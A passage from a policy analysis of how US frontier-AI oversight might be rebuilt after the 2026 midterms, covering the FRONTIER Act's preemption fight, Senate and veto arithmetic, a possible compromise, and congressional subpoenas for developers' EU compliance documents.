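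Illinois has departed from that pattern by requiring audits. CSIS's analysis ended in June 2026, before the summer's incidents became public, and legislators may now be willing to go further. Still, the state laws that passed most easily asked for work that developers were already doing. This is a problem for the claim that work done for Brussels makes US oversight easier to rebuild, because the rules that are easiest to restore also change companies' conduct least. Those rules would add American enforcement and more public information, which Americans now lack, but they would not by themselves make a developer run a test it was not already running.

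Some of the political difficulty of rebuilding US oversight is unrelated to how much work companies must do. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. Another sponsor, Scott Peters, praised the bill's uniform standards in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, but many Democrats dislike the limits on states. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release. The same dispute over state laws has helped block a federal privacy law.

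### Congress after the midterms

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January 2027 Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus.

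The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Trahan was already rewriting it in November and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build its own successors with little human involvement.

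The changes should please Democrats who want to protect state laws, but would not get the bill through the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a vote by refusing to end debate. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would still need four Republicans. Budget legislation can pass with a simple majority, but Senate rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, which probably includes safety duties for developers.

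Trump could then veto it. According to CSIS, his administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 called for a light-touch federal law that would replace state AI laws, and Trahan's rewrite moves away from both goals. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted. Only three Republicans sponsored the original bill.

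The original bill would also constrain the president, because it makes the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted to decide case by case, as Trump did with Anthropic's models in June, would have reason to object.

A compromise is possible. Trump might accept audits in exchange for a law that overrides state laws, or Democrats might attach a few duties to a defence or spending bill that he would find hard to veto. Lau and colleagues reported that members of both parties were already trying to add chip export rules to the annual defence bill. Congress could also use a spending bill to give CAISI more money, which would reduce the government's later costs without imposing any duty on developers.

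If Trump blocks a law until he leaves office, developers' work for the EU will have to stay useful for several years. Suppose his successor signed the FRONTIER Act on March 1, 2029. Officials would have until late August to write the main rules, and existing large developers would not have to publish their frameworks until March 2030. If the government licensed its first assessor in December 2029, very large developers would have until December 2030 to hire one. Work done for the EU might help developers comply as soon as these requirements took effect, but it would not make them take effect sooner.

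Congress can use some of that work sooner. Its committees can subpoena companies for documents without the president's signature or 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats and their allies have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could demand the risk assessments, Model Reports and incident reports that a developer has already prepared for the AI Office, partly because European law required them. Developers might resist, and a subpoena would not oblige them to run new tests.
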